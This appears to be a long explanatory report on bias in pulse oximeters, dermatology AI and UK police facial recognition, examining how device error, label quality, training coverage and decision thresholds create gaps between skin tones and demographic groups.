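Hypoxemia is a low level of oxygen in the blood. It is occult, or hidden, when the oximeter shows an acceptable level. In 2020, researchers at the University of Michigan compared oximeter readings with arterial blood samples taken within 10 minutes of each reading. They counted hypoxemia as hidden when the oximeter showed an oxygen saturation of 92% to 96% but the blood sample showed less than 88%. The table gives the share of oximeter readings between 92% and 96% for which the patient had hidden hypoxemia.

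| Patients | Black patients | White patients |
|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan Hospital, 2020 | 88 of 749 (11.7%) | 99 of 2,778 (3.6%) |
| Intensive care at 178 hospitals, 2014–2015 | 160 of 939 (17.0%) | 546 of 8,795 (6.2%) |

Adjusting the Michigan figures for patients' age, sex and circulatory health barely changed them. But the study used race as a proxy for skin tone and included only patients whose doctors had ordered an arterial blood test.

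*Clinical Outcomes Associated With Overestimation of Oxygen Saturation by Pulse Oximetry* (Fawzy, Wu and colleagues, 2023) linked the error to delayed treatment. The study covered 24,504 Covid-19 patients in a US hospital network where patients became eligible for the drugs remdesivir and dexamethasone when their saturation fell below 94%. Relative to the blood samples, oximeter readings were 0.93 percentage points higher for Black patients than for White patients. In a subset of 8,635 patients, Black patients had 46% higher odds of a reading that hid their need for treatment.

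Patients whose need for treatment the oximeter missed waited a median of 7.3 hours for one of the drugs, compared with 6.5 hours for those whose need it detected. They also had 2.4 times the odds of returning to hospital within 30 days. Among these patients, the delay did not differ significantly by race, so the disparity arose mainly because the oximeter missed Black patients' need more often.

The study probably understates the delays, because every patient in it eventually had a blood test that revealed the problem. But it did not find more deaths among patients with a hidden need. A systematic review, *Racial and Ethnic Disparities in Occult Hypoxemia Prevalence and Clinical Outcomes*, concludes that hidden hypoxemia is likely more common in Black patients, but finds too little evidence to tell whether it harms some groups more than others.

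### Home oximeters in England

In a large English study, *The impact of skin tone on performance of pulse oximeters*, Martin, Doidge and colleagues (2026) measured the skin tone of 903 intensive-care patients with a handheld light meter instead of using race as a stand-in. They then tested five fingertip oximeters that the National Health Service had given people to use at home during the pandemic, comparing 11,018 readings with arterial blood samples.

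At the same blood oxygen level, readings averaged 0.6 to 1.5 percentage points higher for patients with dark skin than for those with light skin, depending on the device. Under the home scheme, people were to seek medical help at a reading of 94% or below. When the true level was 92% or lower, the devices showed more than 94% in 1.2% to 26.9% of cases for light skin and 7.6% to 62.2% for dark skin. A small average difference can have this large an effect because many readings fall close to the threshold.

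The oximeters did not perform worse on dark skin by every measure. All five devices read too low at high oxygen levels, so their higher readings on dark skin could be more accurate in that range. Patients with dark skin also had fewer false alarms. However, the devices tended to be worse overall at distinguishing low from adequate oxygen in patients with darker skin, so changing the threshold would not completely solve the problem.

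Other prospective studies have had mixed results. Martin and colleagues cite a study of 394 critically ill patients that found a larger error in darker skin, and another of 400 hospital inpatients and outpatients that found no effect on accuracy. Both relied on subjective judgments of skin tone. The second may also have had fewer patients with very low oxygen levels, where the error is usually largest. In a laboratory test of 11 fingertip devices, nine did worse on the darkest skin.

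It is also unclear whether the error grows steadily with pigment. Martin and colleagues found that missed cases generally increased as skin got darker. But *Inferential Validity of Digital Health Measures* (2026), which defines hidden hypoxemia as a reading of at least 90% when the true level is below 90%, reports it in 6.6% of observations for light skin, 6.2% for medium skin and 18.9% for dark skin. If missed cases are concentrated among people with the darkest skin, comparisons by race will understate the problem for them.

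The English study was of critically ill patients, who often have poor circulation in their fingers. Poor circulation can worsen the error, so the devices may be more accurate on people at home.

### A million readings or a hundred blood samples

Suppose an oximeter is correct on average for group A but reads 3 points too high for group B. Individual readings vary around these averages with a standard deviation of 2 points. A hospital's model recommends extra oxygen for anyone with a reading below 92%. Among patients whose true saturation is 90%, it would recommend oxygen for 84% in group A but only 31% in group B.

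The developer then adds a million readings from group B, taken with the same device. They average 96%. This average has two parts:

average reading = average true saturation + average error

If a pulse oximeter's readings average 96%, the true average could be 93% with an error of 3 points, or 96% with no error. A million readings are enough to estimate the average reading to within about a hundredth of a point, but we can't tell from them how much of it is error.

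The developer can estimate the error in group B's readings by comparing them with arterial blood samples. If 100 patients from group B each have a reading and a sample taken at the same time, the average difference between the two would fall between 2.6 and 3.4 points in 95% of such studies. Subtracting about 3 points from group B's readings would then raise its recommendation rate to about 84%, the same as group A's.

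Hospital records contain few paired oximeter and arterial blood readings, because drawing arterial blood is painful and doctors usually rely on the oximeter. Putcha and colleagues cite a study of emergency patients with chronic lung disease in which only 1.1% had an arterial test. Patients who get the test may be sicker than others, so an oximeter error estimated from their records may not apply to everyone.

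### The same error in inputs and labels

More records can still help if the oximeter supplies only an input and the label comes from another source. For example, a model that predicts deaths and is given each patient's group could learn that a reading of 93% in group B is as dangerous as 90% in group A, provided the data included enough patients from group B. Without the group information, it would learn a single average risk for each reading, which would mostly reflect the larger group.

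This doesn't work if the label depends on the oximeter too. A model might learn to predict whether a patient's saturation will fall below 90% on the monitor, or whether doctors will start treatment. In both cases the over-reading makes group B patients look healthier in the label as well as the input.

An oximeter error that affects one treatment decision can also affect another. *A requirement for the use of supplementary oxygen to guide medical treatment*, a letter about Covid-19 care in England and Wales, points out that guidelines recommended corticosteroids for patients who were receiving extra oxygen. An oximeter that read too high could therefore delay both treatments. A developer who later used either treatment as a label for severe illness would underestimate severity in patients with darker skin, even though the label contains no oximeter reading.

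The model in *Contactless Oxygen Monitoring with Gated Transformer* (2022) estimates a person's blood oxygen from their breathing, with oximeter readings as its training labels. Those labels were higher on average for Black people than for white people. The model's predictions differed less between the two groups, probably because breathing reveals little about skin color. The researchers interpret this as a correction of the oximeter's bias, which is plausible. But only blood samples could confirm that the predictions are closer to the truth, because a test against the oximeter would count any successful correction as an error.

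The same problem may affect diagnoses of sleep apnea, in which breathing repeatedly stops or weakens during sleep. Sleep studies often use an oximeter to judge its severity. According to *Pulse oximetry may miss sleep apnea in Black patients* (2026), oxygen-based scoring picked up about 20% fewer of the breathing events seen in airflow measurements in Black participants than in white participants. A model trained on the resulting severity scores would learn to underestimate the severity of Black patients' apnea. Here, the airflow measurements provide a second label that doesn't depend on light passing through skin.

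### Would a more diverse calibration panel be enough?

One could argue that the oximeter is a case of poor coverage after all. Its original developers worked with populations that were not racially diverse. Martin and colleagues report that the current international standard requires observations from only 10 people and does not specify their skin tone. If manufacturers had calibrated their devices on more people with dark skin, the readings might not have been biased.

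This argument is about coverage in the data a manufacturer uses to calibrate the device, which is separate from coverage in the data used to train an AI model. A hospital could train a model on a perfectly representative set of patients and still have biased readings for some of them. Blood measurements from dark-skinned volunteers are valuable, as the argument says, but adding them to the calibration panel doesn't remove the error if the device still uses one calibration curve for everyone.

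In the earlier example, a true saturation of 90% gave an R of 0.80 in light skin and 0.68 in dark skin. A manufacturer who fits one curve to a mixed panel therefore has to compromise between the two values.

| Calibration panel | Reading in light skin | Reading in dark skin | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| All light skin | 90% | 93% | 3 points |
| Half light, half dark | 88.5% | 91.5% | 3 points |
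| All dark skin | 87% | 90% | 3 points |

The balanced panel halves the over-reading in dark skin, which would prevent some missed cases, but it makes the device read too low in light skin. The difference between the groups is 3 points with either panel. As in LeCun's example of a face generator trained in Senegal, changing the panel only moves the error from one group to another.

The device also needs information about the skin to remove the difference. A manufacturer could then use the diverse panel to fit a separate curve for each skin tone. The light signal may provide that information. *Good Practice Guide for quantifying uncertainties for machine learning models* (2026) describes attempts to predict skin tone from such signals in data on 823 people, and finds that the signals clearly depend on skin tone. A model trained with blood measurements as labels could use that information to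 correct the error.

Correcting the average error may still not be enough. *Racial Disparities in Pulse Oximetry Cannot Be Fixed With Race-Based Correction* (Patwari, Huang and Bonetta-Misteli, 2022) analyzed 218,000 pairs of readings and blood samples from the same intensive-care database the Michigan team used. Readings were too high by an average of 2.60 points for Black patients and 1.58 for White patients, and the errors also varied more for Black patients. Errors exceeded 10 points in 8.1% of pairs for Black patients and 4.9% for White patients.

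The researchers tested how well a single reading detected a true saturation below 88%.

| Patients and threshold | Low-oxygen cases detected | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| White patients, reading below 88.5% | 30% | 2.5% |
| Black patients, reading below 88.5% | 22% | 2.8% |
| Black patients, reading below 90.5% | 29.4% | 4.0% |

Raising the threshold for Black patients almost equalized detection but left them with more false alarms. No pair of thresholds made both rates equal. For Asian patients, shifting the threshold by 1 point came close to equalizing both, although there was far less data.

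Patwari and colleagues offer two explanations for the wider variation. Melanin weakens the red light, which makes the signal noisier. People recorded as Black also have a wide range of skin tones, so the group combines patients with different average errors. If the range of skin tones accounts for most of the variation, correcting for measured skin tone would work much better than correcting for race. If noise accounts for most of it, the reading contains less information about patients with dark skin, and recalibration can't restore that information. The noise would then set an error floor of the kind Chen and colleagues describe, which only a new measurement can lower.

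### The FDA's draft guidance

On 7 January 2025, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, issued draft guidance titled *Pulse Oximeters for Medical Purposes*. It recommends that manufacturers test each new device on at least 150 healthy people and collect at least 3,000 pairs of readings and blood measurements. At least a quarter of the participants should come from each of three skin-tone groups, and none should have taken part in calibrating the device.

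Under the draft, a device's root-mean-square error, which combines its average error with the variation around it, should also be below 3%. The average error should differ between skin-tone groups by less than 1.5 points at true saturations above 85%, and by less than 3.5 points from 70% to 85%.

The second set of limits matters because the overall error can be acceptable even when the gap between groups is large. The hypothetical oximeter has a standard deviation of 2 points and reads 3 points too high for group B. If half the participants came from group B, its root-mean-square error would be √(2² + ½ × 3²), or about 2.9%, just under the overall limit. But the 3-point gap between the groups would be twice what the draft allows at saturations above 85%.

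Martin and colleagues want stricter limits. They note that 1.5 points is at the upper end of the differences they found, which were enough to produce far more missed cases in people with dark skin. In a commentary summarized in Medical Brief's *Shortcomings of new FDA pulse oximetry guidelines*, Michael Lipnick and others welcome the new approach but warn that it could have unintended consequences unless it is refined.

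The FDA has not yet finalized the guidance, which would not be binding even in its final form. In October 2026, the agency made finalizing it a second-tier priority for fiscal year 2027, according to *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026).

### Correction by software or new sensors

Manufacturers are already marketing pulse oximeters as more equal across skin tones. Medtronic has received FDA clearance for a signal processor designed to give more consistent readings, according to 3BL Media's *Medtronic receives FDA clearance for Nellcor™ pulse*. Pennic (2026) reports in *Philips Earns FDA 510(k) Clearance for Next-Generation Reusable SpO₂ Clip Sensor* that Philips received clearance in July 2026 for a new clip sensor with a stated root-mean-square error of 1.6% across diverse skin tones, well below the FDA's proposed limit. But Martin and colleagues found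 that root-mean-square error is insensitive to differences between skin tones, so rates of missed hypoxemia for each skin tone would be more informative.

Lasers could address the cause more directly, because they emit a much narrower band of wavelengths than LEDs. *Laser-based pulse oximetry eliminates pigmentation effects on oxygen saturation measurements*, a pilot study, found that LED readings for dark and light skin moved further apart as oxygen fell, while a laser prototype's readings barely differed between the two groups. At low oxygen levels, the prototype read slightly higher in light skin, which the researchers suggest could be due to chance or a weaker signal through dark skin. If the signal is weaker, lasers could remove most of the average error but still give noisier readings for people with dark skin.

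## What has narrowed, and what has widened, the gaps in dermatology AI?

The oximeter's error comes from the device, so data from more patients can't remove it. Poor coverage looks more like the problem in AI that diagnoses skin disease from photographs, because most of its training images show light skin. But its labels can also be less accurate for dark skin, and doctors may respond to the same advice differently depending on the patient.

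### Few images of dark skin

Alipour, Burke and Courtney (2024), in *Skin Type Diversity in Skin Lesion Datasets*, identified 54 public datasets of skin images, of which only three recorded skin type. All three used the Fitzpatrick scale, on which type 6 is the darkest. One of them, Fitzpatrick 17k, has 16,577 images, but only 635 show type 6 skin. Another, PAD-UFES-20, has only one such image. The shortage exists partly because skin cancer is rarer in people with dark skin, but unequal access to doctors and poor photographs also contribute.

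The ISIC collection, which many developers use to train skin cancer models, is similarly uneven. Shabu, Ansari and Aslam (2026) report in *A Generative AI Approach for Reducing Skin Tone Bias* that over 70% of its 17,728 images show light skin and fewer than 8% show dark skin.

Models also tend to do worse on dark skin. *Algorithmic Bias in AI-Based Diagnostic Models* (Alluhaibi, 2026) cites a meta-analysis with an AUC of 0.89 for Fitzpatrick types 1 to 3 and 0.82 for types 4 to 6. There is less evidence from clinics. *Dermoscopy at an Inflection Point* (Pham, Chan and colleagues, 2026) notes that studies rarely give error rates by skin tone, and that 96% of the participants in PROVE-AI, which tested a melanoma model on new patients, were White.

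### Fine-tuning on 656 photographs

The best-known evidence that better data can close the gap comes from Daneshjou, Vodrahalli and colleagues (2022), in *Disparities in Dermatology AI Performance on a Diverse, Curated Clinical Image Set*. They built the Diverse Dermatology Images dataset from 656 photographs taken at Stanford's clinics between 2010 and 2020. It has 208 images of light skin (types 1 and 2), 241 of medium skin and 207 of dark skin (types 5 and 6). Biopsies confirmed every diagnosis, and about a quarter of the lesions in both the light and dark groups were cancers.

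The researchers tested three existing models that distinguish cancers from benign lesions. On their developers' test data, these models had AUCs of 0.88 to 0.94, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. All three did much worse on the Stanford photographs, especially those of dark skin. The researchers then fine-tuned the two models whose internal settings they could change. The table shows the AUCs.

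| Model | Light skin, before | Dark skin, before | Light skin, after | Dark skin, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ModelDerm | 0.64 | 0.55 | Not fine-tuned | Not fine-tuned |
| DeepDerm | 0.61 | 0.50 | 0.72 | 0.74 |
| HAM10000 | 0.72 | 0.57 | 0.74 | 0.77 |

Before fine-tuning, DeepDerm detected 69% of cancers on light skin and 23% on dark skin at its original decision threshold. Fine-tuning closed the gap without making results worse for light skin. The researchers also retrained DeepDerm without new images, using three methods designed to make models work equally well across groups, and the gap remained. However, these methods balanced the model across image sources rather than skin tones.

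The results show that the models' failure on dark skin was not inevitable. Fine-tuning could not have raised the AUC to the level for light skin if dark skin had hidden the signs of cancer in these photographs. But each round of fine-tuning used 60% of the images for training and 20% for testing, so the model learned from only about 29 cancers on dark skin and was tested on about 10. The researchers averaged the results of 20 random splits, with 95% intervals such as 0.69 to 0.80 for DeepDerm on dark skin. All the splits reuse the same 656 images, so the intervals don't show how well the models would do at another hospital.

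Fine-tuning also adapted the models to Stanford's photographs. The HAM10000 model had been trained only on dermoscopic images, which are taken through a lit magnifier, while the Stanford images were ordinary close-ups, usually from a phone. Alloula and colleagues found in other skin-lesion data that the source of an image can matter more than the patient's sex or age. Adapting to the Stanford images may explain why DeepDerm improved so much on light skin too.

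### Skin tone or disease?

The cancers also differed between the groups. Common types, such as melanoma and basal cell carcinoma, made up 42 of the 49 cancers on light skin but only 16 of the 48 on dark skin. The others on dark skin included rare cancers that seldom appear in training data. When Daneshjou and colleagues left out uncommon diseases, ModelDerm's AUC was about the same for light skin (0.68) and dark skin (0.70). The gap remained for DeepDerm (0.64 and 0.55) and HAM10000 (0.75 and 0.62), but these figures are imprecise because there were so few cancers. The interval for HAM10000 on dark skin runs from 0.47 to 0.77.

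Fine-tuning therefore added images of dark skin and images of unfamiliar diseases at the same time, so comparing results before and after can't show which closed the gap.

In *Disease Burden over Skin Tone*, Kunwor, Poudel and colleagues (2026) tried to separate the two. They trained a simple classifier on the features extracted by each of four image models, which they left unchanged. With a model trained on skin cancers, balanced accuracy (the average accuracy across categories) was 0.62 for eight familiar categories. It fell to 0.21 for seven categories of mostly non-cancerous conditions, where guessing would score 0.14. Two newer models trained on a wide range of skin images, DermLIP and MONET, scored 0.36 and 0.34 on the same seven categories.

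On the Stanford photographs, the difference between the best-served and worst-served skin-tone groups was 0.10 to 0.18. The cancer model did worst on the lightest skin, while DINOv3, a general-purpose image model, did worst on the darkest. Kunwor and colleagues conclude that unfamiliar diseases matter more than skin tone. But they had only 55 to 77 test images per group. With samples that small, a model equally accurate for everyone would still show a difference of roughly 0.1 by chance, so the results are compatible with either no gap or a large one.

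The drop in performance on diseases missing from the training data affects patients of any skin tone. It creates a gap between skin tones if patients with dark skin have those diseases more often, as they did in the Stanford dataset.

A larger study supports the same conclusion. Rikhye, Loh and colleagues (2025), in *Closing the AI generalisation gap by adjusting for dermatology condition distribution differences*, tested a Google model on 2,250 cases from 22 clinics in the San Francisco Bay Area. The model's errors depended on the type of disease but not significantly on age, sex or skin type. However, only 63 of the patients were recorded as having skin type 5 or 6, too few to rule out a substantial gap.

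Rikhye and colleagues also tested two ways of adding data. For photographs taken by clinicians, the model's top three diagnoses initially included the right one in 73% of cases. Adding a random sample of the clinics' cases to the training data raised this to 74%, while adding cases chosen mainly for diseases that were rare in the original data raised it to 84%. Differences between demographic groups did not change. Better coverage of diseases clearly helped here, but a developer who counted only skin tones would not have seen the need for it.

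In *Performance of Artificial Intelligence Imaging Models in Detecting Dermatological Manifestations*, Aggarwal (2021) trained two models to tell melanoma from basal cell carcinoma, one on lighter skin and one on darker skin, using 150 images for each skin group. The model for lighter skin was more accurate, so equal numbers of images did not close the gap. However, 150 images are too few to show whether the gap would persist in a large dataset.

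Some language models that can read images also have gaps. *Exploring the Diagnostic Capability of Artificial Intelligence in Dermatology* describes a 2025 test on 324 biopsy-confirmed images in which ChatGPT-4o was significantly less accurate at identifying melanoma on darker skin. In *Adapting Large Language Models to Mitigate Skin Tone Biases* (2025), the diagnostic accuracy of SkinGPT-4, a specialized model, differed by 0.10 between the lightest and darkest skin, as judged by one dermatologist. Both models are well behind current ones, so these figures are weak evidence of the size of today's gaps.

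### Synthetic images

Photographs of disease on dark skin are scarce, so some researchers generate synthetic ones. Shabu and colleagues adapted Stable Diffusion, an image generator, using 1,407 real ISIC images of dark skin, and produced 808 new images. Models trained with the extra images were better at outlining lesions in real photographs they had not seen.

A classifier trained on the enlarged dataset was 92% accurate, but this is weak evidence that the synthetic images make diagnosis fairer. The test set mixed real and synthetic images, so the classifier could score well partly by recognizing the generator's style. It was also trained to identify lesions that came from pigment cells, which include both melanomas and harmless moles, rather than to detect cancer. In the original collection, 82% of lesions did not come from pigment cells, so a classifier that always predicted this would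 be right 82% of the time.

*SCGAN-generated skin-tone-balanced extension of the HAM10000 dataset for fairer dermatological AI* (Kabir, 2026) presents 10,000 generated images, half with medium skin and half with dark skin. The mix of diagnoses follows the original dataset, so the new images balance skin tone but add no diseases that HAM10000 lacks.

Synthetic images of this kind can teach a model that skin color alone does not determine the diagnosis. They are less likely to teach it how a disease looks on dark skin if the generator was trained on few real examples. Lyme disease often causes a red or pink rash on light skin, but the rash can be brown, black or purple on dark skin. A generator that only darkened the skin around the rash would produce a misleading picture. Alluhaibi cites evidence that generated skin images can be unreliable for diagnosis.

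The generator can also learn from photographs that nobody has diagnosed. *Generative models improve fairness of medical classifiers under distribution shifts* describes one trained on labeled US cases and unlabeled images from Australia and Colombia. This approach adds real information about new populations without the cost of labeling their images.

### Biopsies and judgments from photographs

Labels for skin photographs come mainly from biopsies or visual review. In a biopsy, a doctor removes some tissue and a pathologist examines it under a microscope. In a visual review, one or more dermatologists decide what the photograph shows, usually without examining the patient. Visual review is much cheaper, and many training sets rely on it.

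Daneshjou and colleagues measured how accurate such labels would be. Three dermatologists judged each Stanford photograph without seeing the biopsy result, and the majority judgment became the label. The table gives approximate counts calculated from the reported rates.

| | Light skin | Dark skin |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs | 208 | 207 |
| Cancers, according to biopsy | 49 | 48 |
| Cancers the dermatologists recognized | 41 (84%) | 19 (40%) |
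| Benign lesions they called cancer | 64 | 33 |
| All lesions they called cancer | 105 (50%) | 52 (25%) |

(The paper's text gives 72% and 59% for the cancers recognized, but its significance test fits the figures in its table, which are used here.)

Cancer was about equally common in people with light and dark skin, but the visual labels made it look twice as common on light skin. A model trained on these labels would learn to underestimate the risk for dark skin, however many photographs it had.

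The rare cancers explain only part of the difference. Among common diseases, the dermatologists recognized 93% of cancers on light skin and 62% on dark skin. Their AUCs were almost equal, at 0.80 and 0.81, so they ranked lesions by likelihood of cancer about equally well in both groups. But they were less ready to call a lesion cancer when it was on dark skin. This comparison includes only 16 cancers on dark skin. The researchers also caution that the test doesn't measure dermatologists' general skill, since in a clinic they can examine the patient and order tests.

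After fine-tuning, both models had a higher AUC on dark skin (0.74 and 0.77) than the dermatologists (0.62). Accurate labels probably contributed. The same number of diverse photographs labeled by eye might have helped much less, because labeling by eye would have missed more than half of the cancers on dark skin.

Biopsy labels exist only for lesions that a doctor decided to biopsy. In an experiment described below, dermatologists were less likely to recommend a biopsy for cutaneous T-cell lymphoma, a potentially fatal cancer, when it appeared on dark skin, so a dataset limited to biopsied lesions would miss some of these cases. Doctors don't normally need a biopsy to diagnose a rash, so developers have to rely on clinical judgment for those labels. Rikhye and colleagues, for example, used a panel of dermatologists. If the panel and the model made the same mistakes on dark skin, the study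 would have counted the model's answers as correct.

### Rating skin tone

To measure a gap between skin tones, researchers also need to label skin tone. The Fitzpatrick scale was designed to classify skin by how it reacts to sunlight, not by its tone. Its original version treated types 1 to 4 as white and only types 5 and 6 as brown or black, so it makes finer distinctions among light skin tones than among dark ones. Shah, Sankhe and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Skin Tone Label Granularity on the Performance and Fairness*, found that how finely researchers divide the scale affects both the accuracy and the bias of the models they train. They recommend replacing the Fitzpatrick scale.

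One alternative is the Monk scale, developed by the sociologist Ellis Monk. A rater matches the skin to one of ten shades. The scale covers dark skin in more detail, but a rater working from a photograph can still mistake poor lighting for pigment. A light meter, like the one Martin and colleagues used in their oximeter study, avoids this problem but requires the patient to be present.

Random rating errors make a gap look smaller than it is:

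measured gap = true gap × (1 − a − b)

Here a is the share of people rated as dark-skinned who actually have light skin, and b is the share of people rated as light-skinned who actually have dark skin. Suppose a dataset has 10,000 cancer patients, 500 of them with dark skin, and a model misses the cancer in 30% of dark-skinned patients and 10% of light-skinned patients. If raters misclassify 5% of each group, they move 475 light-skinned patients into the dark group and 25 dark-skinned patients out of it. Half of the 950 patients now in the dark group have light skin, so the measured gap falls from 20 percentage points to about 10. The effect is this large because dark skin is rare in the dataset.

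Some rating errors are systematic rather than random. If raters overestimate how dark skin is in dim photographs, and dim photographs are also harder to diagnose, the measured gap could be too large. The ratings of the Stanford photographs probably contain few errors of either kind, because they drew on notes from in-person visits and the two dermatologists who checked them changed fewer than 1%. In the Bay Area study, skin type was unknown for more than 500 patients, which further weakens its finding that skin type made no difference.

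### Doctors with AI help

A model that is equally accurate for all skin tones may still not help all patients equally. *Deep learning-aided decision support for diagnosis of skin disease across skin tones* (Groh, Badri and colleagues, 2024) reports an online experiment that tested this with physicians from 39 countries. The main analysis covers 296 dermatologists and 350 primary care physicians. Each looked at photographs of rashes and similar conditions and typed up to three possible diagnoses. They then saw a model's suggestion and could ignore it, add it to their list or make it their leading diagnosis.

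The researchers had fine-tuned the model on 31,219 diverse images, partly because of the Stanford results. On the eight main diseases in the experiment, it was right for 58% of the images of dark skin and 56% of those of light skin. Half of the physicians instead saw an artificially improved version, which simulated future systems. The table shows the real model's results for those eight diseases.

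| | Dermatologists | Primary care physicians |
|---|---|---|
| Leading diagnosis correct, without AI | 27% | 13% |
| Leading diagnosis correct, with AI | 36% | 22% |
| Gap between light and dark skin | No significant change | Widened by 5 points |

Without AI, both groups of physicians were 3 to 5 points less accurate in their leading diagnosis on dark skin than on light skin. With AI, primary care physicians improved on both, but more on light skin.

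An invented example shows how a fair model can have this effect. A doctor correctly diagnoses 15% of cases on light skin and 12% on dark skin. When the doctor is wrong, the model suggests the correct diagnosis 57% of the time for both groups. The doctor adopts 25% of these correct suggestions for light skin but only 15% for dark skin.

| | Light skin | Dark skin | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without AI | 15% | 12% | 3 points |
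| With AI, unequal uptake | 27.1% | 19.5% | 7.6 points |
| With AI, a quarter adopted for both | 27.1% | 24.5% | 2.6 points |

If the doctor adopted correct suggestions equally often for both groups, the gap would narrow slightly, because there are more mistakes to correct on dark skin. The gap widens only because the doctor is worse at recognizing good advice about dark skin.

Groh and colleagues offer a similar explanation. The model prompts physicians to consider another disease, and primary care physicians may know less about what they can rule out on dark skin. Consistent with this, primary care physicians who saw mostly or only white patients were 7 points less accurate on dark skin than on light skin, counting all three of their diagnoses, and two thirds of all primary care physicians said they had not had enough training in diagnosing patients of color. But the experiment didn't test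 the explanation directly. The model's correct answers on dark skin may also have more often concerned cases the physicians already knew, which would have made its advice less useful even if they had trusted it equally.

More training images of dark skin might not have prevented the gap from widening, since the model was already as accurate on dark skin as on light. Training the physicians might help more. The design of the tool matters too, since the order of the buttons on the screen affected how often physicians adopted a suggestion as their leading diagnosis, but the order had no clear effect on the gap.

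The physicians in the experiment had only one photograph per case and no medical history, and the correct answers came from textbooks, atlases and dermatologists' judgment rather than biopsies.

Nobody seems to have replicated the result. Ding, Chin and colleagues searched for studies of physicians' and medical students' accuracy up to June 2026 and found 16 (*Diagnostic accuracy in dermatology across skin tones*, 2026). The study behind this result was the only one with AI assistance. Accuracy was lower on dark skin in 11 of the 16, so the gap without AI is better established than AI's effect on it. None of the studies took place in a country where most people have dark skin. Doctors in such a country would have more experience with dark-skinned patients, so a study there could test whether experience keeps AI advice from widening the gap.

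## Can a well-trained system still fail a group in use?

In Groh and colleagues' experiment, a model that was equally accurate on light and dark skin still widened a gap because of how physicians used its advice. Whoever runs an AI system also chooses its decision threshold, where it is used, and which images it is used on. These choices can create or widen a gap even if the training data doesn't change.

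### Searching 19 million custody photographs

British police use facial recognition to search the Police National Database, which holds about 19 million photographs of people in custody. An officer submits a picture of an unknown person, often from a security camera or a phone. The software returns a list of the people who look most similar, leaving out anyone who scores below a similarity threshold. A trained user and an investigating officer then compare the faces by eye. Forces make about 25,000 searches a month, according to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of tests it commissioned.

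The National Physical Laboratory, the UK's national measurement institute, ran those tests, and the government published the results in December 2025. *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) covers the software then in use, made by Cognitec. The testers searched for 401 volunteers in a set of about 180,000 custody photographs, with roughly equal numbers of Asian, Black and white women and men.

With no threshold, the software ranked the right person first in 3,510 of 3,513 searches, so its accuracy could hardly differ between groups. The gaps appeared when the testers searched for people who weren't in the database. The table shows how often such a search returned at least one wrong person, by the group of the person in the submitted picture. The second column shows how often the software found people who were in the database.

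| Threshold | Right person found | False positives, white | False positives, Asian | False positives, Black | False positives, Black women |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 91.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 0.85 | 97.4% | 0.0% | 0.2% | 0.6% | 1.2% |
| 0.80 | 99.0% | 0.04% | 4.0% | 5.5% | 9.9% |
| 0.75 | 99.5% | 2.4% | 18.6% | 23.7% | 38.5% |
| 0.70 | 99.8% | 11.6% | 43.7% | 51.0% | 71.6% |

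At a threshold of 0.80, the false positive rate was about 100 times as high for Asian as for white subjects. That ratio is very imprecise, because the 0.04% rate for white subjects has a standard error just as large and probably comes from a single volunteer. The difference between the two rates is still much too large to be due to chance.

The highest threshold, 0.90, removed the false positives but created a different gap. The software then failed to find 13.1% of Black subjects who were in the database, compared with 8.7% of white and 2.1% of Asian subjects.

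### One threshold, two distributions

As with the diabetes cut-off, the rates differ because the same threshold falls at a different point in each group's distribution of scores. In an invented example, police search for 1,000 people from each of two groups, none of whom are in the database. For each search, the table records the highest score the software gives a wrong person. The scores are equally spread in both groups but average 0.08 higher in group B.

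| Highest score for a wrong person | Searches, group A | Searches, group B |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.60 | 500 | 159 |
| 0.60 to 0.70 | 395 | 440 |
| 0.70 to 0.75 | 75 | 210 |
| 0.75 to 0.80 | 24 | 124 |
| 0.80 to 0.85 | 5 | 50 |
| Above 0.85 | 1 | 17 |

At a threshold of 0.80, 6 searches in group A and 67 in group B return a wrong person. Lowering the threshold to 0.75 raises these figures to 30 and 191. The gap widens from 61 searches to 161, although the ratio falls from about 11 to 6. Raising the threshold to 0.85 shrinks the gap to 16 searches but increases the ratio to 17. A ratio such as "100 times" is therefore a poor guide to how many people are affected.

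Police could set a separate threshold of about 0.88 for group B. That would cut group B's false positives to roughly the level group A has at 0.80, but, as usual with a higher threshold, the system would miss more matches. Police would also have to judge an unknown person's group from a picture that may be blurred.

### Who gets listed by mistake

A false positive may make someone in the database a suspect in a crime they had nothing to do with. The person wrongly matched usually belongs to the same group as the person in the submitted picture, so each group's risk also depends on whose pictures police submit. The National Physical Laboratory calculated the effect at a threshold of 0.70, assuming the mix of submitted pictures matched recent arrests in England and Wales. Asian men would appear in about 7% of the pictures but make up 27% of the people wrongly placed at the top of the list,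 while White men would appear in 69% of the pictures and make up 29%.

These shares would differ in the real database. The test set had as many photographs of Black women as of white men, but police arrest far more white men. The real database also has about 100 times as many photographs, which creates many more chances for a false match at any given threshold.

### A threshold raised and lowered again

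The government published the tests more than a year after police chiefs learned of the problem. *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*, by Wilding and Boffey, describes the sequence of events from internal documents. In September 2024, police chiefs learned from the laboratory's review that the software suggested wrong matches more often for pictures of women, Black people and people aged 40 and under. The National Police Chiefs' Council ordered a higher threshold, which greatly reduced the bias but also cut the share of searches that returned a potential match from 56% to 14%. Forces complained that they were getting fewer leads, and the council reversed the decision the following month.

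The software and its training data were the same before and after each change, so the threshold in use determined how large the harm could be. The episode doesn't show why the scores differ between groups. Poor coverage in Cognitec's training data is one possible reason, but nobody tested it here.

The fall from 56% to 14% also doesn't measure how many real suspects the police lost, because both figures include every search that returned someone, right or wrong. Some of the lost leads were false positives that would have wasted officers' time, but many were probably correct. Even though the volunteers' pictures were mostly sharp and well lit, the system missed 8% of the people in the database at the highest threshold tested. Blurred pictures from security cameras would tend to produce lower scores for the right person, so a high threshold would miss more people.

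The Home Office and the police chiefs refused to tell the reporters which threshold was in use, but the Home Office wrote that the police setting finds the right person in over 99% of searches when that person is in the database. In the laboratory's results, this corresponds to a threshold of about 0.80 or lower, where the gaps in false positives between groups are large.

The government's main defense is that trained people check every result, and that police must find other evidence before acting on a match. The laboratory did not test how well these checks work. In the hospital that used the cost-based risk score, doctors' review corrected little of the disparity. By November 2025, forces had reported no wrongful arrests from searches of the database, but police and crime commissioners in England and Wales called the lack of known harm "more by luck than design", according to DIGIT.

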